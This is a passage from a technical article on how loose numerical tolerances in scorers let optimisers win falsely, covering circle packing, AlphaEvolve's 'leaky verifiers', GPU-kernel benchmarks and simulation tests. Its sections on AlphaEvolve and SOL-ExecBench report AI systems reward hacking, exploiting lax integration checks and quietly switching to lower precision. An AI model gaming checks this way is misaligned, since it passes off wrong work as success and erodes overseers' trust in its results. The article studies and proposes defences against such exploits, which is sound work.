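where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative tolerance. If both are 0.01 and r is 1, every output from 0.98 to 1.02 passes. If r is 0.001, the limits are about −0.009 and 0.011, so an output of 0 passes too.

Wrong answers that fall within a checker's tolerance do little harm unless the score rewards them. If the score improves towards the edge of the tolerance, a search for the highest score will end up there. For example, a packing problem rewards larger circles, and a coding benchmark rewards faster programs.

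### Circles that overlap by a millionth

Circle packing has become a standard test for systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a scorer keeps the best versions. The usual task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) states the exact rules. Every circle must lie inside the square, and any two circles i and j, with centres (x, y) and radii r, must satisfy

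(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

In the best known packing, circles touch each other or the walls in 78 places. Where two circles touch, the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, so rounding the coordinates to float64 can create an overlap of around 10⁻¹⁶. A scorer with no tolerance may then reject the packing.

Suppose the scorer instead ignores any violation of up to 0.000001. A search can then raise its score without finding a better arrangement, by adding half of that tolerance to every radius in a valid packing. Touching circles now overlap by exactly 0.000001, which is within the tolerance, and the total rises by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013. Spreading the circles out slightly, to use the rest of the tolerance at the walls, brings the gain to about 0.000016.

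*ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that OpenEvolve's scorer allows violations of 0.000001 and ShinkaEvolve's allows 0.0000001, while Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve allows no overlap. AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586276, and ShinkaEvolve then reported 2.635983283.

An exact check shows how much of ShinkaEvolve's total may depend on the tolerance. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026) gives a packing with every coordinate and radius written to 50 decimal places. Its checking program treats these numbers as exact fractions, and the conditions need only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so nothing is rounded. The packing satisfies all 429 conditions, four for each circle and one for each of the 325 pairs, and its radii add up to 2.635983085. This total agrees with the record in Packomania's online table, *The best known packings of variable-sized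 circles in a square*.

ShinkaEvolve's figure is 0.0000002 higher than that of the best known packing without overlap, so a program that found that packing would appear to have done worse. ShinkaEvolve's improvement over AlphaEvolve was real, because its lead is about 600 times larger than this excess, and it also reports a second figure for zero tolerance. The tolerance could have added about eight times as much as the excess, which may therefore have come from the optimiser's own rounding limits rather than from selection for overlap.

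Other programs use the tolerance on purpose. For a similar task with 21 circles in a rectangle, *SpecEvo* (2026) advises keeping centres at least as far apart as "the sum of their radii minus the tolerance".

The overlaps are easy to remove. If no violation exceeds 0.0000001, subtracting that amount from every radius makes the packing valid and lowers the total by 0.0000026. *ThetaEvolve* searches with a tolerance, then shrinks the circles for its final result. The program in *EvoDuet* (2026) shrinks them until every condition holds. Its total of 2.635983084918461 exceeds the exactly checked packing's by about 10⁻¹², a lead so small that only an exact check of the coordinates could confirm it.

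### AlphaEvolve and leaky verifiers

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited weaknesses in the scorer instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve exploited "overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions", among other faults.

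Georgiev and colleagues call a verifier leaky if it can accept a wrong answer. One cause is checking a condition at only some of the points where it should hold. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it at multiples of 0.1. The function (x − 0.04)(x − 0.06) passes, because it is negative only between 0.04 and 0.06.

The clearest exploit came from the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Its score is the smallest value of

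∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

for any shift t from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

Numerical integration estimates the area under a function from its height at a limited number of points. If the function dips narrowly to zero at exactly those points, the estimate is zero, however large the true area is. This score divides by the square of an area, so underestimating that area can raise the score. As with time-step errors in physics simulators, exact arithmetic would not help, because the error comes from the choice of points.

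Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. Their integrals are finite sums. The overlap is linear between shifts of a whole number of steps, so the verifier can find the true minimum by checking only those shifts and the ends of the range. Searches among step functions improved the best known results on several related problems.

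Rounding was also a concern in a problem where the verifier had to find the last sign change of a function built from polynomials. Cancellation between large terms can hide a sign change or create a false one. The researchers compared a fast floating-point verifier that could accept invalid answers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use fractions and extra digits of precision.

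The researchers also changed the scoring rule so that cheating would not improve the score. When AlphaEvolve packed copies of a shape into a larger copy, the score was the size of the larger copy plus a penalty for overlap, and lower scores were better. The researchers set the penalty high enough that removing overlaps could always improve the score.

AlphaEvolve did not exploit every tolerance. One task was to stack blocks so that the top one hung as far as possible over the edge of a table. For stacks of four or more blocks, the scorer's tolerances would have allowed an overhang slightly larger than the true maximum. AlphaEvolve instead found the correct formula and subtracted twice the tolerance to stay within the limit.

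### From an approximate answer to a proof

A tolerance is safe if a theorem covers every answer it accepts. The kissing problem is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. For each pair of spheres with centres less than 2 apart, the scorer added the shortfall to a total. Rounding often keeps this total from reaching zero, so Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists. Float64 numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so measuring such small shortfalls requires more precision than float64 has.

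AlphaEvolve also searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where the average of any polynomial, up to a chosen degree, equals its average over the whole sphere. The scorer accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸. AlphaEvolve found sets that would improve on published results, including one with 198 points for polynomials up to degree 19. The researchers call these sets candidates because nobody had yet proved that an exact design lies near each one.

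Interval arithmetic can provide such proofs when a condition involves square roots or other functions whose values fractions cannot represent exactly. The verifier accepts a condition only if the whole interval lies on the correct side of the limit. If two circles touch exactly, the interval for the gap between them will usually contain small negative numbers, so the verifier cannot accept them until they are made slightly smaller.

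A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, doesn't depend on the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues used one for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, in a geometry based on remainders after division by a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many primes, a second AI system wrote a general proof, and a third translated it into Lean, a language for formal proofs. In 2025 this approach worked only for fairly elementary arguments, and the researchers checked the proof for the four-dimensional version by hand.

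### Faster code that passes the comparison

Coding agents now write and tune kernels for graphics processors. Benchmarks rank the kernels by speed if their outputs pass a numerical comparison. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.0001 for float32 tasks and 0.01 for float16 and bfloat16 tasks.

The float32 tolerance is loose enough that a kernel could round every output below 0.5 to float16 and always pass. Between 0.25 and 0.5, this rounding changes a number by at most 0.000122, while the test allows an error of at least 0.000125. The margin is wider for smaller numbers. Doing the whole calculation in float16 adds further errors, but it can be much faster, because graphics processors multiply 16-bit matrices faster than float32 ones.

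In *SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia's 235-task benchmark, some agents wrote kernels that did float32 tasks in float16 without permission and converted the results back to float32. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) classed this as reward hacking. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking, but that figure includes tricks unrelated to precision.

In response, they tightened the tolerances. For each float32 or bfloat16 task, they now run the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and multiply that by 1.25. They still allow lower precision if the input and output formats match and the results meet the tighter limit.

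*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports speed-ups for two incorrect kernels that passed KernelBench's test in bfloat16. The task was to apply softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The results in each row must add up to 1, so a typical result is about 0.0000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance. An output of all zeros would therefore pass.

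- One kernel applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers. Each row added up to 384 instead of 1, but the kernel passed with a speed-up of 1.741 times.
- The other wrote only 0.3% of the output and passed with a speed-up of 283 times.

The researchers treated the first kernel as their best result for two days. They investigated the second because its speed was physically impossible for a task limited by memory transfers. Neither kernel gained its speed from lower precision, and the language model that wrote them had not been trained against this test, so they look more like mistakes that the tolerance hid than learned exploits. If developers used the test as a reward, training would favour such kernels.

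Agarwal and colleagues replaced the absolute tolerance with limits relative to the size of the output. The overall error must be below 2%, and the largest single error must be below 5% of the largest correct value. An output of all zeros has an error of 100% on both measures. They also check properties that the correct answer must have, such as rows that sum to 1. The original fault is easy to repeat, as shown by the first draft of their benchmark, where the largest output in one task was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

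### What passing kernels do inside a model

A small error in one kernel may have no effect on a model's answers, or it may grow as it passes through later layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put 1,160 published kernels that passed KernelBench's tolerances into 13 models. They ran 2,739 comparisons, each with one kernel replaced:

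| Effect on the model | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| At least one output changed | 55.3% |
| More than 10% of outputs changed | 9.1% |
| Accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points | 5.3% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 50 points | 0.4% |

In the worst case, the accuracy of the language model Gemma-4-E4B on a multiple-choice test fell from 67.0% to 5.5%. In a similar case, 840 of the 1,000 questions produced an infinite or NaN score. This suggests overflow on inputs unlike those in the kernel test. A tighter tolerance on the original test inputs might not have caught it.

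Wang and colleagues also added random errors of up to 0.01 to the output of one operation at a time. In a larger Gemma model in float16, errors added after one of the normalisation steps changed 73.6% of the answers, but errors added to the final layer changed none. One tolerance for all operations will therefore be too loose for some and needlessly strict for others.

### Tolerances derived from error bounds

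Loose tolerances are also common in ordinary software. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds that testers typically set them 10 to 1,000 times wider than a kernel's measured error. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, describes a test in vLLM that allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 and missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory. Shi also estimates, from the histories of 11 kernel libraries, that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

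An accurate kernel can fail a test because the reference program is inaccurate. In one of Shi's examples, a bfloat16 kernel returned 0.00146484, close to the float64 value of 0.00146491. The bfloat16 reference program returned 0.0018158, so the kernel failed the usual comparison even though its answer was more accurate. Computing the reference in float64 fixes this without widening the tolerance to make up for a poor reference.

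The right tolerance also depends on the input. For one normalisation kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of near-zero numbers. A fixed tolerance of 0.125 would accept errors up to 20 times larger than necessary on the ordinary inputs.

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for every output. The tester specifies the intended calculation and a precision plan, which states where the kernel may round and to which format. The tool computes the answer in float64 and tracks the possible rounding errors through each step. For a sum of n products, it assumes that each rounding error averages zero regardless of the earlier ones, so its limit grows with √n instead of n. For 10,000 products, this limit is roughly 100 times tighter before applying a safety factor.

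The tool numoracle accepted all 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two graphics processors. It caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels on one of the processors, while four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. Its assumption about average errors can fail on inputs such as long lists of identical numbers, so it also has a mode that uses worst-case limits.

Better tolerances do not catch every faulty kernel. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined a collection of kernels that had passed other tests and judged 62.1% of them wrong. For 39.5% of the collection, the fault did not depend on the choice of tolerance. Some of those kernels crashed, for example, or gave a different answer on each run.

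### When lower precision is legitimate

Benchmarks differ on whether lower precision counts as cheating. Under the review rules in *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write scientific computing kernels, lower precision is never a defect or a form of reward hacking. Reviewers separately record whether the acceptance test caught any loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues treat lower precision as an exploit unless the result meets their tighter tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) also allows mixed precision but cuts KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001.

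Lower precision is a normal way to make neural networks faster, and a float16 kernel still does the calculation, unlike a kernel that leaves most of its output blank. The float16 kernel is legitimate if the task specifies only how accurate the result must be and the kernel meets that requirement on all intended inputs. If the task requires float32 arithmetic, the same kernel breaks the rules even when its output passes. Many benchmark tasks provide a float32 reference program and a tolerance but don't specify which of the two defines the task. A precision plan like Shi's removes the ambiguity because it specifies which roundings the kernel may perform.

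*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead judges a numerical difference by its effect on the accuracy of the model that uses the kernel. This measures what users of that model care about, and it can catch errors that a test of the kernel alone would miss. But Wang and colleagues' results show that an error of the same size can be harmless in one part of a model and do serious damage in another, so a kernel that passes in one model needs a new test before use in another.

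## Tests that separate a numerical artefact from a real solution

A tester can compare a kernel's output with the correct answer, but nobody knows in advance how far an evolved creature should walk. Researchers can instead change one part of the calculation and rerun the same candidate. If its score falls sharply, the part they changed indicates the cause.

### Changing the number format

The simplest test is to run the same candidate in float64 instead of float32. If the high score disappears, it probably depended on the arithmetic. But float64 has more digits and a wider range, so this test doesn't show whether the cause was rounding or overflow.

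Changing a number format's range while keeping its precision fixed can show whether overflow or underflow affected a result. TensorFloat-32, a format on some Nvidia chips, combines the precision of float16 with the range of float32. If a float16 score changes in TensorFloat-32, overflow or underflow was involved. *CPFloat* (Fasi and Mikaitis, 2023) describes a library that imitates such formats in software and lets the user set precision and range separately.

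A result can agree across several floating-point formats and still be wrong, so agreement proves much less than disagreement. *Twofolds in C and C++* (2014) repeats a calculation by Rump that gives about 1.1726 in float32, float64 and an 80-bit format. A 128-bit format gives −0.8274, so the three matching results don't even have the right sign.

William Kahan's *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* (2006) explains how this can happen, using a sequence devised by Jean-Michel Muller. It starts with 4 and 4.25, and each new value is

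108 − (815 − 1500 / value before last) / last value.

In exact arithmetic the sequence approaches 5, but with either 53 or 64 binary digits it settles at 100. The general solution combines powers of 3, 5 and 100, and these starting values make the coefficient of the power of 100 exactly zero. The first rounding error makes that coefficient slightly nonzero, and the resulting term then grows by a factor of 20 per step relative to the power of 5. Using more digits only delays the failure, and computing the 80th value correctly takes more than about 340 binary digits. Comparing the 53-digit and 64-digit runs step by step would reveal the problem, because they move away from 5 at different steps.

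In another of Kahan's examples, extra digits almost never help. The program computes (eᶻ − 1)/z, with a special rule that returns 1 when z is 0. Here z should be 0, but rounding makes it a tiny nonzero number, so eᶻ rounds to 1 and the answer is 0. Higher precision makes z smaller, so eᶻ still rounds to 1 and the answer stays wrong. Kahan recommends rerunning parts of a program with every operation rounded up and then with every operation rounded down. This takes little effort and usually exposes sensitivity to rounding, but it can miss the error in this example.

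### Halving the time step

A test that shortens the time step should keep the simulated duration and the rate at which the controller acts the same. Otherwise, the shorter step also lets the controller react faster.

Time-step error shrinks with the step, as it did for the weight on a spring under explicit Euler, but rounding error usually doesn't. For example, the float32 creature 20,000 metres from the origin appeared to crawl at 0.39 metres per second instead of 0.3. Halving the time step leaves the apparent speed at 0.39, because each movement still rounds up, now to one float32 spacing. Halving it again makes each movement round to zero, and the creature stops. This test is therefore best run in float64.

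Halving the time step can shrink or enlarge a collision error. If a stiff spring pushes the bodies apart, halving the step roughly halves the deepest overlap, so the spring stores about a quarter of the energy. But if the simulator removes the whole overlap in one step, a false overlap of fixed size throws the bodies apart twice as fast when the step is halved.

### Changing the order of addition or the hardware

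A researcher can test whether rounding affects a score by adding the terms of a sum in reverse, using another processor or changing the compiler's settings. If the score changes, rounding affects it, but the test doesn't show which score is right. Even a single addition can give different results on different machines. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes Intel hardware that rounds a result to an 80-bit format and then again to float64, which sometimes gives a different number from rounding once.

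*Verificarlo* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015) measured how compiler optimisation affects compensated summation. With aggressive optimisation, the compiler treated the correction for lost digits as always zero and deleted it. The accuracy of a sum of 100,000 numbers fell from 7.3 to 5.8 decimal digits.

Errors that don't depend on order, such as the one that keeps the stone on Phobos rising, survive this test.

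### Perturbing the last digits at random

Monte Carlo arithmetic adds a small random error to each operation and runs the whole program many times. In its simplest mode, the computer replaces an exact result x with

round(x + 2^(e − t) × ξ),

where 2ᵉ is the next power of two above the size of x, t is the number of binary digits, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. For 1,000 + 0.2 with float16's 11 digits, the random error lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The result rounds to 1,000.5 in 40% of runs and to 1,000 in the rest, so it averages 1,000.2. Another mode perturbs the inputs of each operation instead, which exposes cancellation.

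The spread of the final results gives an estimate of how many decimal digits are reliable:

digits = −log₁₀(standard deviation / |mean|).

A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.005 has three reliable digits. Comparing the mean with the original score is more useful for detecting an exploit such as the float16 robot's.

Verificarlo is a compiler tool that inserts the random errors automatically after optimisation, so it detected the damage to the compensated sum. CADNA, an older library, did not detect it because it works on the source code. It also requires the programmer to change the number types there. CADNA runs three copies of a calculation together and randomly rounds each operation up or down. It needs far fewer runs than Verificarlo and can warn about particular unstable operations. Denis and colleagues report that summing a million numbers took 0.056 seconds with the original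 program and 2.9 seconds with CADNA. With Verificarlo, 128 runs took 835 seconds, or 54 seconds on 16 threads.

CADNA can underestimate or overestimate how many digits of a result are reliable. In one test, the program correctly returned 10, but CADNA reported no reliable digits because one of its copies of the calculation took the square root of a negative number. In another, the correct answer was −50 and the program returned −0.02. CADNA returned about −103,000 and reported three reliable digits, while Verificarlo correctly reported none.

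*Fuzzy PyTorch* brings these methods to neural networks and runs 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, a comparable tool, but it works only on CPUs and typically needs ten or more runs. In a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech, the accuracy scores had about six stable digits, while the probabilities used to choose the labels had only about four. Accuracy counts only correct labels and can miss this instability, so it is worth also recording the model's outputs before they are converted to labels.

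Monte Carlo arithmetic does not reveal time-step error, because every run makes the same approximation. It can also miss severe rounding errors. According to Kahan, all randomised arithmetic gives an incorrect limit of 100 for Muller's sequence.

### Auditing energy and momentum

Energy at the end of a step should equal the energy at the start, plus the work done by the motors, minus losses to friction and damping. Any surplus has no source in the simulated world. Checking the balance separately after integration and after collision handling shows which stage created the surplus. Integration errors usually build up gradually, while a contact error can add a lot of energy at once. When the can shot out of the basket in PhysX, its kinetic energy rose about 12,000-fold in one step.

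Momentum can reveal other faults, such as the one that let Sims's jumpers lift themselves without an outside force.

An energy audit would not catch the float16 robot, because its speed is normal even though its stored position is wrong. Comparing distance with speed multiplied by time would reveal the error, since the stored position changes by 5.5 metres when the speed accounts for only 3. The audit also needs some tolerance, because energy fluctuates even with a good integration method. It should reject any balance that is infinite or NaN.

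In a simulation that isn't chaotic, the false part of a score typically responds as follows:

| Test | Rounding error | Overflow | Time-step error | Collision bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More digits, same range | Usually shrinks | Stays | Stays | Usually stays |
| Wider range, same digits | Stays | Disappears if the range is wide enough | Stays | Usually stays |
| Half the time step | Stays or grows | Usually stays | Shrinks | Shrinks, stays or grows |
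| New order or hardware | Often changes | May change | Stays | Usually stays |
| Random last digits | Scatters or averages out | Usually stays | Stays | Usually stays |
| Energy audit | Often too small to see | Infinity or NaN | Gradual surplus or loss | Sudden surplus at contact |

### Comparing distributions instead of trajectories

In a chaotic simulation, each of these changes alters the trajectory, even for a candidate that doesn't exploit numerical error. A single different score after a change of precision is therefore weak evidence of an artefact. It is more useful to check whether the distribution of scores has changed.

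Suppose two controllers make a simulated robot walk for 20 seconds, and a researcher repeats each run eight times with random changes to the last digits. The scores are distances in metres:

| Controller | Original score | Scores in perturbed runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 9.1, 10.8, 9.9, 10.5, 8.7, 11.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 |
| B | 14.0 | 3.2, 2.8, 13.6, 3.5, 2.1, 3.9, 2.6, 4.3 | 4.5 |

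A search that ran each controller once would choose B. Controller A never repeats its original walk exactly, but it covers about the same distance each time. B's score depended on a sequence of events that recurred in only one of eight runs.

This doesn't prove that B exploited rounding, because exact arithmetic might also give 14 metres from that precise start. In that case, B has found a real but extremely fragile walk. Either way, the walk is unlikely to work on a real robot.

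The test also doesn't rule out a numerical artefact in A, which might gain energy from the time step in every run. To check, the researcher should repeat the eight runs with half the step. A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so each mean is uncertain by about 0.3 and the difference between two such means by about 0.4. A new mean of 9.8 would be no cause for concern, but a mean of 6 would suggest that the time step was inflating A's score.

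Low precision can also distort the distribution itself. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) tracked every possible starting value of four simple chaotic systems, including the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). They measured the error as the average distance that probability would have to move to restore the correct distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from the correct distribution, the error of the running average reached 0.01 after 381 steps in float32, which has 24 significant bits, and after 12 steps in float16, which has 11.

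More digits didn't always reduce the long-run error, which was 0.016 with 23 digits and 0.097 with 24. From an evenly spread start, the 24-digit average was most accurate after 95 steps, when its error was about 200 times smaller than in the long run. Ah-Weng and Coveney therefore recommend many short runs over a few long ones. Random rounding didn't always reduce the error either. For another map, it made the final error 165 times smaller than ordinary rounding did with 24 digits, but 2.4 times larger with 11.

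Such distortions may be rarer in a robot simulator, because it has far more possible states than these one-variable maps. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) notes that the statistics of computed chaotic orbits are often reasonably good, and that nobody has fully explained why.

### Noise during training

Researchers can also add perturbations during the search, so that fragile candidates score badly from the start. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres wide. They evolved its controllers in a simulator with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real sensors and motors, or with twice that much. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

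| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages only five evolved controllers, and the marks are subjective, but the failures are informative. One controller evolved without noise learned to turn exactly 90 degrees and circle the room forever. The real robot's turns varied slightly, and because the controller was blind on one side, the robot hit things. Other controllers scored very well or very badly depending on where they started, much like controller B.

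Too much noise in the simulator created a new exploit, in which a light-seeking controller needed the noise to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. The real robot had less noise, and under this controller it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

The modern version, domain randomisation, varies properties such as mass, friction and motor delay between training episodes. Its main drawback is that it makes controllers cautious. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained controllers for a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they had hidden from the training program. The score was a penalty, so values closer to zero were better. It was −771 without measurements and −344 with ten measured runs of the hidden pendulum. Once measurements were available, training over the widest range of masses and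 lengths around the estimate scored 165 to 198 points worse than training on the estimate alone. But the training simulator had the right equations and only two unknowns, so the pendulum was unusually easy to estimate from measurements.

Training for the worst case has a similar drawback. He and Xu (2026) conclude in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that it helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but "wastes performance otherwise".

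Randomisation also covers only variations that the simulator can represent. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk. With standard randomisation, it succeeded in 94.1% of simulated attempts within the training ranges and 89.5% in wider ones. When they added springiness to the joints, which the training simulator lacked, the robot stopped making progress. On a real gym mat, it fell with every trained controller.

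Their alternative applied forces that small random neural networks computed from the robot's movements. It succeeded in 99.7% and 98.4% of the same simulated attempts, and all its controllers crossed the mat. Under normal conditions they tracked about as well as those from standard randomisation, so robustness need not always reduce performance.

Varying the scene can also help. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports more success on real robots after training with varied camera positions and table heights, but this result provides little evidence about faulty physics.

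None of these modern studies isolates rounding error. Noise that averages to zero should break exploits that depend on an exact sequence of rounded values, but it doesn't remove an error that always favours the same behaviour. Sims's swimmers would still have gained energy from twitching with noisy sensors. To disrupt that kind of error, the noise has to change its source, for example by varying the time step or the distance from the origin.

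### When the search adapts to the test

If a search uses a test to choose the winner, that test becomes part of the score. For example, a search might average each controller's distance over the same eight perturbations. If a thousand controllers are equally good and their scores scatter like A's, the winner's average will be about 0.9 metres too high, because the winner is the controller that best suits those eight perturbations. Retesting it on eight new perturbations would remove most of that advantage.

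Fresh random numbers don't help if the test always misses the same kind of error. A search that requires similar scores in float32 and float64 can still select for time-step error, which is the same in both. A search that rejects energy gains above 5% can select for gains of 4%. The Khepera controller that needed extra noise had adapted to the noise that was meant to make it robust.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends evaluating policies on settings, sensor conditions and delays kept out of training. To catch numerical exploits, researchers can similarly reserve a time step, a starting region or a whole simulator for the final check. An exact recheck is better for a mathematical construction. If the winning candidate fails the reserved test and researchers search again, they need a new test, because repeated rejections select for candidates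 that pass the old one.
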